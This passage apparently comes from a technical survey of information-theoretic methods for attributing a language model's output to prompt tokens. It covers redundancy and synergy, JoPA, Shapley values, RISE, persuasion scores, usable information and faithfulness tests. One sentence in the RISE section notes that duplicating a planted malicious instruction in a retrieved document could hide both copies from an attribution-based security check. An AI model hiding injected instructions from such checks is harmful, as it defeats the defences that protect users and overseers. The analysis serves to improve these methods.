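Information theorists call the pattern in the top row redundancy and the one in the bottom row synergy. Replacing one token at a time keeps the rest of the prompt fixed, so it produces the figures in the middle column. The two mentions of the allergy each score zero even though together they determine the answer, while the allergy and the product each score 1 bit but carry only 1 bit in total. A ranking of single tokens can therefore place a fact that the writer repeated for emphasis below an incidental word that appears once. A statement in the prompt can also be redundant with something the model learned in training.

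A repeated fact can score zero for different reasons, depending on the replacements. If their weights come from the surrounding text, each mention makes the other fully predictable, so neither can score above zero.

If the analyst instead replaces one of two mentions of penicillin with "peanuts" half the time, regardless of the other mention, some of the prompts contradict themselves. The score then depends on how the model handles contradictions. If the model answers no whenever either mention is "penicillin", both mentions still score zero. If it follows only the later mention, that mention scores 1 bit and the earlier one scores zero. Such replacements can show which mention the model uses, but only by testing it on prompts that rarely occur in practice.

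To find out whether two tokens A and B are redundant, the analyst can replace each one separately, then both together, and calculate

I(A, B; Y) − I(A; Y | B) − I(B; Y | A)

with the rest of the prompt held fixed throughout. The result is 1 bit for the repeated allergy and −1 bit for the allergy and the product. For the allergen and the cue in the toy model it is zero. A prompt of 30 tokens has 435 pairs, so in practice it makes sense to start with repeated names, synonyms and words that refer to each other.

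A result of zero can also mean that redundancy and synergy are both present and cancel out. Partial information decomposition is an attempt to separate them by dividing the information that two parts of a prompt, A and B, carry about the answer into four amounts: what either part provides on its own (redundancy), what only A provides, what only B provides, and what only the two together provide (synergy). Mutual information supplies three equations for these four unknowns, so the decomposition also needs a definition of one of them, usually the redundancy.

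Researchers dispute how to define redundancy. Suppose A and B are independent fair bits and the answer reports both. One definition measures how much information A and B each give about a given answer and counts the smaller amount as redundant. Knowing either one narrows four possible answers to two, which is 1 bit of information, so this definition finds 1 bit of redundancy. Critics object that A and B provide different facts and should have no redundancy. The mutual informations in the table don't depend on how redundancy is defined, so they are safer to report.

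### Comparing spans of different lengths

The chain rule holds for any order of the parts. With X₁ last, it becomes

I(X₁, X₂; Y | rest) = I(X₂; Y | rest) + I(X₁; Y | X₂, rest)

The last term is the information in X₁ with everything else in the prompt fixed. The term before it cannot be negative, so on average over prompts, a span carries at least as much information given the rest of the prompt as any part of the span carries given everything outside that part. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) state this result in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* and suggest in the proof that it needs extra assumptions, but the order above shows that it doesn't.

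But for a single prompt, a span can score lower than one of its parts. Suppose the toy prompt also includes whether the amoxicillin comes from a normal or a recalled batch. For a normal batch, the probability of a no is 0.9 with a penicillin allergy and 0.2 with a peanut allergy, as before. For a recalled batch, it is 0.9 with either allergy. All four combinations are equally likely, and the actual prompt contains "penicillin" and "normal".

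With the batch held fixed, "penicillin" has a KL score of 0.422 bits. Replacing the allergen and the batch together gives an average probability of "no" of (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.725. This is closer to the actual 0.9 because recalled batches also lead to a "no", so the span scores only 0.135 bits. Averaged over all four prompts, the span scores higher than the allergen, at 0.316 bits compared with 0.199.

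Longer spans therefore have an advantage in any comparison of mutual information. A paragraph always scores at least as high as its best sentence, so its ranking first is uninformative. Dividing by the number of tokens overcorrects for length. If the 0.397 bits of a 20-token sentence come from the word "penicillin", the sentence gets 0.02 bits per token and may rank below a short phrase that hardly matters.

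It is better to compare spans of the same kind, such as sentences with sentences. One can also compare a word with the sentence around it, since the difference between their average scores is the information that the other words in the sentence would provide if the word were unknown.

### Words that the tokenizer splits

The fragments of a word are an extreme case of redundancy. Suppose the tokenizer splits "penicillin" into "pen", "ic" and "illin", and the only possible allergens are penicillin and peanuts. Any two of the fragments then determine the third. With weights from the text on both sides, each fragment scores zero, while the whole word scores 0.710 bits for the reply "No" in the original toy model. Adding up the fragments' scores cannot recover the word's score, so the analyst has to replace the word as a unit.

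The formula that Shilpika and colleagues use for one token also works for whole words. The term p(x′ | a) becomes the product of the probabilities of the word's tokens, each given the text before it. The alternatives don't need to have the same number of tokens. Using whole words also avoids non-words such as "Passentence".

Names, dates and fixed expressions also need to be grouped. In a real vocabulary, the other fragments of a word rarely determine a missing one completely, so each fragment may have a small score instead of zero. These scores mostly reflect how the tokenizer splits the word, and they can differ between two models that use the word in the same way.

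### Searching for a set of tokens

An analyst often doesn't know in advance which tokens belong together, so Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *JOPA*, search for the set of tokens whose joint removal most reduces the probability of the model's original response. One of their examples is the prompt "Write a story about a doctor and his patient." Removing "doctor" changes little because "patient" suggests a doctor, and vice versa. They report that removing one token at a time picks out "his" as the most important token.

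The user of JoPA chooses the set size, k. The algorithm computes the gradient of the response's probability once and starts with the k tokens with the largest gradients. It then repeatedly proposes swapping a token in the set for one outside it, favouring tokens with large gradients, and keeps the swap if masking the new set makes the response less probable. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's weights. JoPA's score compares the actual prompt with a fixed filler, so it is not a mutual information.

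Chang and colleagues tested it with k = 3 on two 7-billion-parameter models, using 100 to 120 prompts from each of three datasets. The table gives the probability of the original response after masking, divided by its probability before. Both probabilities are geometric means over the response tokens, and a lower ratio means a larger effect. The method used here from Captum, a software library, removes tokens one at a time.

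| Model and type of prompt | Three random tokens | Captum | JoPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, instructions | 0.842 | 0.602 | 0.549 |
| Llama-2, technology news | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.604 |
| Llama-2, mental-health questions | 0.958 | 0.760 | 0.701 |
| Vicuna, instructions | 0.891 | 0.654 | 0.589 |
| Vicuna, technology news | 0.891 | 0.376 | 0.317 |
| Vicuna, mental-health questions | 0.972 | 0.811 | 0.783 |

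A ratio of 0.604 corresponds to a pointwise score of about 0.73 bits per response token. JoPA has the lowest ratio in every row, but it is designed to minimise a quantity close to this ratio. A more independent test is to let the model write a new response to the masked prompt and compare its meaning with that of the original response. Lower similarity again means a larger effect. On the news prompts, the similarity for Llama-2 was 0.841 with JoPA and 0.900 with Captum. For Vicuna, the two methods were practically tied, at 0.772 and 0.775.

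The instruction-following and news examples include a prompt about books in which "publish" and "publishing" were redundant. Masking either word alone left the response much the same, but masking both changed it substantially.

JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt, while Captum took between 1,170 and 1,807 seconds. The implementation probably explains much of this gap, since a fixed response requires only one run for each removed token, and few of the prompts had more than a few hundred tokens.

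The search is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, a set that no single exchange can improve. This is a weakness when tokens are highly redundant. If two tokens are exact substitutes and neither is in the current set, bringing in one of them has no effect, so the algorithm has no basis for accepting the exchange. Starting from several different sets would reduce this risk. The set size k also matters, because a set of two tokens cannot reveal the effect of a fact that the prompt states three times.

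The result also doesn't show how the tokens in the set interact. For a set of three, masking each of its eight subsets would show whether the tokens are redundant or synergistic, or whether each influences the prediction separately.

### Averaging over subsets

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members, turns joint effects into a single score for each token. In terms of information, the analyst starts with all tokens unknown and reveals them one after another. Each token receives the information it adds at its turn, and its Shapley value is the average of this over all possible orders:

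φ(x) = average of [ v(S with x) − v(S) ]

S is the set of tokens revealed before x, and v(S) is the information in S about the answer. The chain rule applies to any order of revealing the tokens, so the values always add up to the information in the whole prompt.

When the allergy is repeated, each mention contributes 1 bit if added first and nothing if added second, so its Shapley value is half a bit. The allergy and the product also get half a bit each, because each contributes nothing if added first and 1 bit if added second. Shapley values therefore keep a repeated fact from scoring zero, but they give the same scores for redundancy and synergy, so a reader can't tell from the half bit whether deleting one mention is safe.

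Calculating v(S) for every subset is impossible for long texts, since 30 tokens already have more than a billion subsets. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by replacing the language model with a much simpler predictor. It stores each context token with an embedding of the words before it in its sentence. To explain a token in the response, it embeds the question and the response so far, then finds the stored entries with the most similar embeddings. The value of a subset is 1 if its nearest entries predict the response token and 0 otherwise.

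This makes exact Shapley values practical to compute. The computation time grows with the square of the number of context tokens, or linearly if only the nearest entry counts, as in all the paper's experiments. The stored embeddings take about 100 kilobytes for a Wikipedia page. But the method uses subsets of the stored entries and never runs the language model on a shortened prompt. It assumes that the model took a token from the place in the context where the same token follows similar words.

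That assumption works for answers that copy names or numbers from a document, but it fails for the toy prompt. The answer "No" doesn't occur in the prompt's text, so no stored entry can predict it, and every token, including "penicillin", would score zero.

Xiao and colleagues compared TokenShapley with an earlier method that matches the model's internal representations of context and response tokens. On QuoteSum, where people marked which passage each part of an answer came from, TokenShapley found the right passage 91 to 93% of the time, depending on the model. On a similar dataset with 197 examples, it reached 82 to 85%. Xiao and colleagues report an improvement of 11 to 23% over their own rerun of the earlier method. That method's originally published scores were higher than in the rerun, only about 2 points below TokenShapley's on QuoteSum and 7 points below on the smaller dataset.

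These tests show whether a method finds the passage that supports an answer, which may not be the passage the model used. Only the test on news articles, one of the five datasets, measured the effect on the model. It removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the summary fell. For Llama-3, it fell by 1.01 with TokenShapley and by 1.38 with ContextCite, which does rerun the model on shortened contexts.

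### Repetition in long contexts and memory

Assistants often receive prompts that combine instructions, retrieved documents, earlier conversation and stored memories, so the same statement may appear several times. Sengupta and colleagues designed RISE to prevent this repetition from inflating a statement's importance. RISE scores each unit of the context, such as a passage or a conversation turn, by its mutual information with the output given all the other units. It then divides each score by the total so that the scores add up to one.

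They illustrate the aim with a traveller who asks for directions. Person A says to turn left, B repeats this, C says to turn right, and the traveller turns left. They think a good explanation should mainly credit A and give B almost nothing. But A and B are interchangeable in the formula, and they prove that two exact copies both score zero, so A gets no credit either.

This also contradicts another of their results, that adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of the original units unchanged. If one unit determines the answer, it has 1 bit of information, but adding a copy reduces the original's score to zero. This matters for security, one of the uses they propose, because an attacker who plants a malicious instruction twice in a retrieved document could push both copies to the bottom of the ranking. Scoring all copies of a statement as one span would restore the full bit.

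Dividing by the total also hides the size of the scores. Two units with 1 bit each receive a share of one half, and so do two units with 0.001 bits each, so the original values in bits are more informative. If all scores are zero, the shares are undefined, and RISE adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

The experiments provide little evidence that RISE improves on simpler methods. One test used 20 questions with duplicated or paraphrased context and measured how much the duplication split the credit, with lower scores being better. RISE scored 0.50, a method that removes or alters units scored 0.73, and attention weights scored 0.29. In a second test, on GPT-2 with 30 prompts, RISE and the removal of one unit at a time had identical results on both measures. Some similarity is expected because both methods keep the rest of the context fixed.

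In one example, removal assigned 92% of the credit to the question, while a light version of RISE assigned the question almost none and divided the credit among the instructions and three passages. Sengupta and colleagues consider this an improvement because removing a question disrupts any answer. But replacing the question with another would normally change the answer too, so a score near zero seems a poor measure of what the model relied on.

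RISE can avoid rerunning the model for each unit by estimating the mutual information from stored representations of many prompts. This saves computing time, but the estimate is difficult to make with few examples. If two units always occur together in the data, no such estimate can show which of them the model uses.

Sengupta and colleagues also propose using these scores to shorten a context. Their procedure keeps the most recent units and adds the older ones that carry the most information given the recent ones. It scores each older unit separately, so two copies of a useful passage both score high and may both be selected. Choosing passages one at a time, and scoring each given those already chosen, would exclude the second copy. This approach could still miss two passages that are useful only together.

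## Averaging over many prompts

The scores so far describe a single prompt, or one slot in a prompt whose other words stay fixed. A developer needs an average over many prompts to learn whether retrieved documents change a model's answers in general, or whether word order matters to its predictions.

The analyst can compute the mutual information within each prompt and then average the results, or pool the predictions from all prompts and compute it once. Pooling can hide an effect completely, as in the earlier example with amoxicillin and peanut oil, where the allergen's opposite effects cancel. Averaging the separate values avoids this:

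average information = Σ π(rest) · I(X; Y | rest)

Here π(rest) is the share of prompts with that remaining text. The average depends on these shares as well as on the model. Suppose a hospital's assistant answers questions about amoxicillin and about visiting hours. The allergen carries 0.397 bits in the amoxicillin questions and none in the others. If 80% of the questions are about amoxicillin, the average is 0.318 bits. If 10% are, it is 0.040 bits. A claim that a model makes little use of patients' allergies is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the prompts.

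### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du and colleagues averaged in this way over 600 one-sentence passages for each topic, with equal weight. Their persuasion score is the KL score of one passage, and their susceptibility score is the mutual information for one question. They worded each question four ways, two open and two yes-or-no.

Each name appears in only six of the 600 passages: two plain statements, two emphatic ones and two denials. For a question about Slovenia, the other 594 passages are about other countries. With 600 equally weighted passages, no passage can score above log₂ 600 = 9.23 bits, so the six relevant ones can add at most 0.092 bits to the average. A susceptibility score well above that mostly reflects passages that don't mention Slovenia. Such a score is a reasonable measure of how easily unrelated text changes the answer, but a poor measure of how readily the model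 accepts a claim about Slovenia.

The paper's formal definition would instead weight each passage by the probability the language model gives to the passage followed by the question, which would probably favour passages on the same subject as the question. Equal weights are simpler and remove an inconsistency. One formula in the paper averages over passages regardless of the question, while another is conditional on the question, and the two agree only if the choice of passage doesn't depend on the question.

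Susceptibility scores varied little when Du and colleagues reworded the yes-or-no questions. They varied more between the two open wordings, since "The capital of Slovenia is" allows more continuations than "What is the capital of Slovenia?" Drawing new sets of passages also changed the scores little, so 600 sentences seem enough for a stable average over sentences of this kind. News articles or search results could give quite different averages, and Du and colleagues list the choice of passages as a limitation of their study.

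### What counts as having no passage

The paper defines the persuasion score as a comparison with the average over all the passages. But Du and colleagues also write that a passage with a score of zero did not change the model's answers at all, which would be true if the comparison were with the question alone. In describing their experiments, they specify equal weights for the susceptibility score but give no separate procedure for the persuasion score's baseline.

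The difference can be large. Suppose a model is asked for Slovenia's capital and answers "Ljubljana" with probability 0.9 and "Oz" with probability 0.1. A passage about another country does not change these probabilities, while a passage stating that the capital is Oz swaps them.

| Comparison | Score of the passage about Oz (bits) | Score of a passage about another country (bits) | Average score (bits) |
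|---|---|---|---|
| Average over passages, 1% of them about Oz | 2.437 | 0.0005 | 0.025 |
| Average over passages, half of them about Oz | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| The question alone, half of the passages about Oz | 2.536 | 0 | 1.268 |

In the middle row, a passage that changes nothing scores as high as one that reverses the answer, because the average prediction is exactly halfway between the predictions for the two passages. Persuasion scores from different collections of passages are therefore not comparable. Using the question alone as the baseline gives the expected ranking, but the scores no longer average to the mutual information, which is 0.531 bits in this row too. To rank passages by how far they move the model from its original answer, it is better to use the question alone as the baseline and report the mutual information separately.

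### High scores without a change of answer

Persuasion scores were poor predictors of changed answers on yes-or-no questions. Besides the pull of single words, Du and colleagues suggest that this may be because the question itself names a possible answer.

A second check gave a similar result. For each question, Du and colleagues calculated how often the 6.9-billion-parameter model gave its original answer rather than the passage's, leaving out passages after which it gave neither. Questions with a high share of original answers should have low susceptibility, and most open questions fit this pattern. For yes-or-no questions, the highest susceptibility scores fell as the share rose, but typical scores increased. The original answer to every yes-or-no question was "yes", and the researchers suspect that the passages made the model more confident in it.

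This would be enough to weaken the link between persuasion scores and changed answers, because a KL score measures the size of a shift but not its direction. Suppose the baseline probability of "yes" is 0.6. A passage that raises it to 0.99 scores 0.662 bits without changing the answer, while one that lowers it to 0.45 changes the answer but scores only 0.066 bits. Grouping "Yes" with "yes" would not help, since the probability moves between yes and no.

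Other results also suggest that single words strongly influence yes-or-no questions. Emphatic statements scored higher than plain ones for most yes-or-no topics but few open ones. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for denials differed significantly from those for plain statements in 88% of yes-or-no topics and 74% of open ones, but were higher in some and lower in others.

*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a passage moves the model's original answers towards a chosen target distribution. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability between outcomes. The score is useful for testing whether a passage shifts the model's answers towards a particular claim, but it is not in bits and does not average to a mutual information.

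### Familiar names in older and newer models

Besides comparing real names with invented ones, Du and colleagues tested whether susceptibility falls as the amount of training text about a name rises. They counted how often a name and its correct answer occurred within 50 words of each other in the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. The rank correlation between this count and susceptibility was −0.23 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The highest susceptibility scores fell as the count rose, but many rare pairs also had low scores. The pattern was similar for the number of links a name had in a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people, places and things.

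A correlation of −0.23 is weak, and the Pythia models are several generations old. Later work on stronger models supports the role of knowledge more clearly than the role of frequency. *When to Trust Context* (2025) tested six models, some commercial, on passages containing altered facts. Their answers agreed with the false passage more often when their knowledge of the fact was missing or uncertain than when it was strong.

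*MemoReason* (2026) compares OLMo-3-7B-Think's accuracy on 100 documents before and after invented names replace the original ones. Each document has 12 questions and ten invented versions. If frequent names helped the model recall facts, accuracy should drop more on documents that contain them. The correlation between name frequency and the drop in accuracy was −0.103 (95% confidence interval −0.252 to 0.028), so there was no clear relationship. This result doesn't rule out an effect of training, because the average frequency of the names in a document is only a rough guide to what a model knows about the document's subject.

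Counting names in the training data is impossible when a company keeps that data private. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) instead uses word frequencies from a general collection of web pages, Wikipedia and news. This allows comparisons between open and closed models, but the frequencies are an even less direct measure of what each model has learned. It seems better to identify familiar facts by asking the model the question several times without a passage and checking whether it consistently answers correctly.

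### Information that a model can learn to use

A different kind of average measures how much a type of context helps a model predict text after training on it. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, applied a measure called usable information, which Yilun Xu and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. In principle, the analyst trains one model with the context X and another without it, and compares their average surprise at the text Y that follows:

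usable information = lowest loss without X − lowest loss with X

The loss is the average of −log₂ p(Y), and "lowest" refers to the best model of a given class. Usable information differs from mutual information when the models in that class cannot exploit a connection. In one of O'Connor and Andreas's examples, a text contains a hashed password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to reverse. The hash has a lot of mutual information with the password, since few passwords match it, but it gives a language model no usable information. Adding the password itself to the text sharply increases the usable information but barely changes the mutual information.

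O'Connor and Andreas trained models with the design of GPT-2 from scratch on about 103 million words of Wikipedia. They altered 512 tokens of earlier text, trained a new model on texts altered in that way, and measured how well it predicted the unaltered text that followed. The share of usable information that an alteration removes is

(loss with altered text − loss with full text) / (loss without the text − loss with full text)

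For example, suppose the loss is 4.20 bits per token without the earlier text, 4.00 with all of it, and 4.04 with only its nouns. Deleting the other words then removes 0.04 of the 0.20 bits of usable information, or 20%. The table gives results for the first 256 tokens after the altered text and for the next 256.

| Change to the earlier text | Information removed, first 256 tokens | Information removed, next 256 tokens |
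|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle words within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only named entities and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Substitute the 512 tokens before it | 55% | 69% |

Keeping only the nouns removed 20% of the usable information for the first 256 tokens, and keeping nouns and verbs removed 13%. Text from just before the earlier text in the same article was a poor substitute for it (last row of the table), which suggests that the earlier text does more than indicate the topic. For the more distant tokens, keeping only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs improved predictions. Deleting words cannot add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the deletions reduced overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training texts.

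These percentages are shares of a small total. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity (2 raised to the loss in bits) by only about 4%, which is a drop in loss of about 0.06 bits per token. Most words in an encyclopedia article depend little on text several hundred words back, but a few may depend on it completely. Swapping words within groups of three can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man" and still have a small effect on the average. So these averages are not evidence that word order is unimportant for a particular question, such as who has the allergy.

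### Altering the context with and without retraining

To compare the two approaches, O'Connor and Andreas also trained a model on ordinary text, sometimes with part of the earlier context blanked out, and altered the text only when testing the model. Shuffling words within groups of three still had a fairly small effect on predictions of the first 256 tokens. But keeping only words of certain parts of speech, which had removed little usable information before, now made predictions much worse.

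The drop in the test-only experiment comes partly from lost information and partly from the model's difficulty in reading an unfamiliar kind of text, the problem that Hase and colleagues described for masked words. Retraining removes most of that difficulty, but it produces a different model. The results therefore describe what models of that type can learn to use rather than what the original model uses.

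This distinction matters when prompts repeat a fact. If every prompt names the allergy twice, a model retrained without the earlier mention can learn to rely on the later one, so the usable information hardly falls. But the original model may still depend heavily on the earlier mention. Explaining a deployed model's behaviour therefore requires altering its prompts without retraining it, and choosing replacements that resemble ordinary text. Usable information is more helpful for deciding what to keep when preparing training data or shortening contexts for a new model.

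The models in this study are tiny by current standards, and O'Connor and Andreas caution that the results might differ for tasks such as answering questions. The percentages are now of historical interest, but the difference between altering a prompt and retraining on altered prompts applies to models of any size.

### Which words contribute most

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, asked what kinds of earlier words contribute most to a prediction. They split the logits for the next token into a contribution from each earlier token plus a remainder. Subtracting one token's contribution and applying the softmax function gives a prediction without it. The score, ΔLP, is

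ΔLP = log₂ p(y | full context) − log₂ p(y | context without the token's contribution)

ΔLP has the form of a pointwise score, but it compares the model's prediction with the prediction when a word's contribution is removed, rather than with an average over alternative words, so it doesn't average to a mutual information. Computing it takes only one run of the model. The split into per-word contributions is exact because Oh and Schuler hold parts of the internal computation, such as the attention weights, at their values for the full context. ΔLP can therefore miss much of a word's effect if the word matters mainly because it directs the model's attention to other words.

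They applied the score to a version of the OPT language model with about 125 million parameters, using a collection of news, conversations, blogs and other English texts. For each predicted word, they took the earlier word with the highest ΔLP, which gave 162,882 pairs. They then used a regression to test which properties of a pair were associated with a high score. One property was pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. They calculated it from a large news collection, both for adjacent words and for words in the same document.

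| Property of the word pair | Coefficient in the final regression | Gain in log-likelihood when added |
|---|---|---|
| Association as adjacent words | 1.220 | 6,151 |
| Association within documents | 1.286 | 3,195 |
| Grammatical link, such as verb and object | 1.055 | 1,982 |
| Reference to the same person or thing | 0.123 | 26 |

The log-likelihood measures how well the regression fits the data. Oh and Schuler conclude that the model relied mainly on words that often occur together, such as "medical" and "hospital", and less on grammar or reference. Shared reference clearly had a small effect, but the evidence that the model relied less on grammar is weaker, because grammar's coefficient is close to those for association. The researchers added the properties one at a time, starting with the one that improved the fit most, so any improvement that either association or grammar could explain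 counted towards association.

In a further test, the earlier words with the highest ΔLP in the sentence were grammatically linked to the predicted word 56% of the time, compared with 29% for randomly chosen words. The figure was highest, at 83%, for adjectives and the nouns they modify, which often occur together. It was also 70% for verbs and their direct objects, even though these had no strong association on average. Grammar therefore seems to matter in some cases apart from how strongly the words are associated.

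Earlier mentions of the same person or thing mattered mostly when the model could repeat a word. For singular names, the highest-scoring earlier word belonged to such a mention 61% of the time, against 23% for a simple rule that picked the most recent word of the same type. For personal pronouns, the figure was 27%, below the rule's 37%. A high average score for names in a prompt may come from copying, so an analyst who wants to know whether a model tracks who is who should examine pronouns separately. These results are for one small model, and larger models may well handle pronouns better.

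### Comparing hundreds of models

Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) use a similar average to compare 481 models in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*. They took 10,000 prompts with fixed responses from each of two instruction datasets, Tulu3 and Infinity-Instruct. For each model, they calculated the log-probability of every response with its prompt and subtracted its log-probability with an empty prompt. This gives a list of 10,000 numbers for each model and dataset, which describes how the model connects prompts with responses. Models with similar lists lie close together on a map, and the average of each list is an estimate of mutual information.

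This average usually rose on the dataset a model had trained on and fell on the other. For example, further training on Tulu3 raised the small model SmolLM2's average from 78.2 to 112.4 nats per response on that dataset and lowered it from 50.3 to 46.5 on Infinity-Instruct. A model trained on Infinity-Instruct changed in the expected directions but only slightly, by +0.4 on that dataset and −1.6 on Tulu3. Oyama and colleagues report only four such comparisons, so the results are promising but don't establish that the average can detect training data.

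The average measures how much the prompts help a model predict other people's responses, because the responses come from the datasets rather than from the models. This means it is also not quite a mutual information. A model that writes responses very different from those in the datasets could depend just as much on its prompts and still have a low average.

Using an empty prompt as the baseline causes a further difference. If the 10,000 prompts were the whole population and the baseline were an average over all of them, no response could score above ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats, the same ceiling as for a single token. The published averages are between 38 and 112 nats. The mutual information for the far larger population of possible prompts could exceed 9.2 nats, but a comparison with an empty prompt cannot establish its value. Oyama and colleagues tested the substitution on 26 models by comparing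 its estimates with ones that averaged each response's probability over ten other prompts. The two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.69, so the empty prompt preserves much of the order of the models, though many could rank differently.

Their work also helps with planning an average. With N independent prompts and M responses for each, the variance of an average score is

variance = (variance between prompts) / N + (average variance within prompts) / (N · M)

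Oyama and colleagues derived this for distances between models, but it holds for any score that the analyst calculates for each response and then averages. Suppose the variance is 1 between prompts and 4 within them, and the budget allows 1,000 responses. One response to each of 1,000 prompts gives the average a variance of 0.005, while ten responses to each of 100 prompts give it a variance of 0.014. Using more prompts is therefore better if adding them takes no extra resources. The exception is mutual information estimated by counting responses, which needs many responses per prompt to limit the upward bias of small samples.

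## Testing an attribution and comparing it with other methods

A score in bits can follow its formula exactly and still miss the words that affect the model's output, for example because the replacements were poor. Faithfulness tests check for this by altering the tokens that an attribution ranks high and measuring whether the model's output changes as much as the ranking implies.

### Five tests on one prompt

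Suppose somebody writes "Penicillin gave me hives. Can I take amoxicillin, please?" and a model replies "No" with a probability of 0.9. The analyst scores three of the words, and removes a word by putting a neutral filler in its place. In this invented example, the removals have the following effects:

| Words removed | Probability of "No" | Drop in log-probability (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| "please" | 0.9 | 0 |
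| "hives", with or without "please" | 0.8 | 0.170 |
| "Penicillin", with or without "please" | 0.6 | 0.585 |
| "Penicillin" and "hives", with or without "please" | 0.3 | 1.585 |

Attribution A gives "Penicillin" a score of 0.585, "hives" 0.170 and "please" 0. Attribution B gives "please" 0.6, "Penicillin" 0.3 and "hives" 0.1.

Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the k highest-scoring words. Sufficiency is the drop after removing all the other words, so a low value is good. For attribution A with k = 1, removing "Penicillin" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.585 bits, and removing everything else gives a sufficiency of 0.170 bits.

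A deletion curve shows the drop as the analyst removes words one after another, starting with the highest-scoring word. The average drop for attribution A is (0.585 + 1.585 + 1.585) / 3 = 1.252 bits.

The other two tests use many removals, in this example all seven possible ones. For each removal, the analyst adds up the scores of the removed words and treats the sum as a prediction of the drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual drops. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between them.

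| Test | Attribution A | Attribution B | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, k = 1 | 0.585 | 0 | higher |
| Sufficiency, k = 1 | 0.170 | 1.585 | lower |
| Average of the deletion curve | 1.252 | 0.723 | higher |
| Infidelity | 0.197 | 0.368 | lower |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.29 | higher |

Attribution A does best on every test, but its infidelity is not zero. Removing "Penicillin" and "hives" together changes the prediction by 1.585 bits, while their scores add up to 0.755. The rank correlation is still perfect because the predicted effects are in the right order. Doubling all of A's scores would lower its infidelity to 0.108 and leave the other four results unchanged. Infidelity is therefore a poor test for KL scores, which don't add up across tokens.

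### Why the test can favour a method

Attribution A scores each word by the drop from removing that word alone, using the same filler as the tests. Its top word therefore had to have the highest possible comprehensiveness for k = 1. Pham and colleagues found that input marginalization had a similar advantage when the test replaced words with BERT's suggestions.

The advantage of a replacement-based score in a replacement-based test follows from the formula. The pointwise score of a token x for a response r is log₂ p(r | x) minus log₂ Σ B(x′) · p(r | x′), where B is the replacement distribution. If a test draws one replacement from B, the average drop in log-probability is

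average drop = log₂ p(r | x) − Σ B(x′) · log₂ p(r | x′)

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the average drop is at least as large as the score. In the toy model with a weight of 0.9 for "penicillin", the score for a no is 0.117 bits and the average drop is 0.1 × 2.170 = 0.217 bits. A token with a high score is therefore certain to have a large average drop in this test. The test is a good check of the software, but it can't establish that B was the right distribution. To check B, the analyst should repeat the test with another kind of removal, such as deletion.

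### The probabilistic score against five rivals

Shilpika and colleagues compared their pointwise score with five other methods. Input × Gradient multiplies a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, by the gradient of the output. Gradient Shapley averages gradients over several inputs between a baseline and the real prompt. Occlusion masks one token at a time, LIME fits a simple model to the results of many altered prompts, and ReAgent replaces tokens with plausible alternatives.

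The researchers compared their score with rival methods on six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, using the same seven short prompts as in their other experiments. The metrics were infidelity, a normalised deletion curve, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The researchers report that in most cases their score did better than the rivals or came close to them. The library that supplied the rival methods did not support the two OLMo models, and ReAgent did not run on Llama.

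This is weak evidence that the score is more faithful. "Within a close range" has no stated threshold, and the deletion test worked by replacement, which favours both this score and ReAgent. There were also only seven prompts, and if two methods were equally good, one or the other would still win on at least five of them 45% of the time. Running the prompts on six models adds less evidence than using new prompts would, because whatever is unusual about a prompt is likely to affect all the models. The results do suggest that the score, which has a clear meaning in bits, is not much worse than common methods on short prompts.

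The other methods also have settings that affect their results, such as the share of tokens that ReAgent replaces. Shilpika and colleagues suggest using their own probabilistic score, which has no such settings, to guide the choice. But this would make the other methods agree with that score, whether or not it is faithful. Choosing the settings with a separate faithfulness test seems safer.

### ContextCite: random removals and a linear model

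The probabilistic score needs over a million runs for a short prompt, so it is impractical for an assistant that answers from long documents. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that uses less computation to find the sentences that led a model to make a particular statement. These sentences don't always support the statement, because a model can misread a sentence and write something false as a result.

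ContextCite splits the context into sentences and creates altered versions that keep or drop each sentence with equal probability. It runs the model on each version, records the probability p of the original statement, and converts it to log odds, ln [p / (1 − p)]. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log odds based on which sentences are present, and each sentence's weight is its score.

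When the context has more sentences than there are runs, many sets of weights would fit the data equally well. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences had most of the influence, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

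When effects don't add up, the weights of the best linear fit cannot distinguish redundancy from synergy. The fit divides the joint effect equally between two copies of a fact, and also between two facts that matter only together. Shapley values have the same limitation.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. They measured the drop after removing the top one, three or five sentences, and the rank correlation for random removals. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat removing one sentence at a time, averaging attention weights, measuring gradients and comparing the meanings of sentences. Both measures involve deleting sentences, as ContextCite does, so it had the kind of advantage described above.

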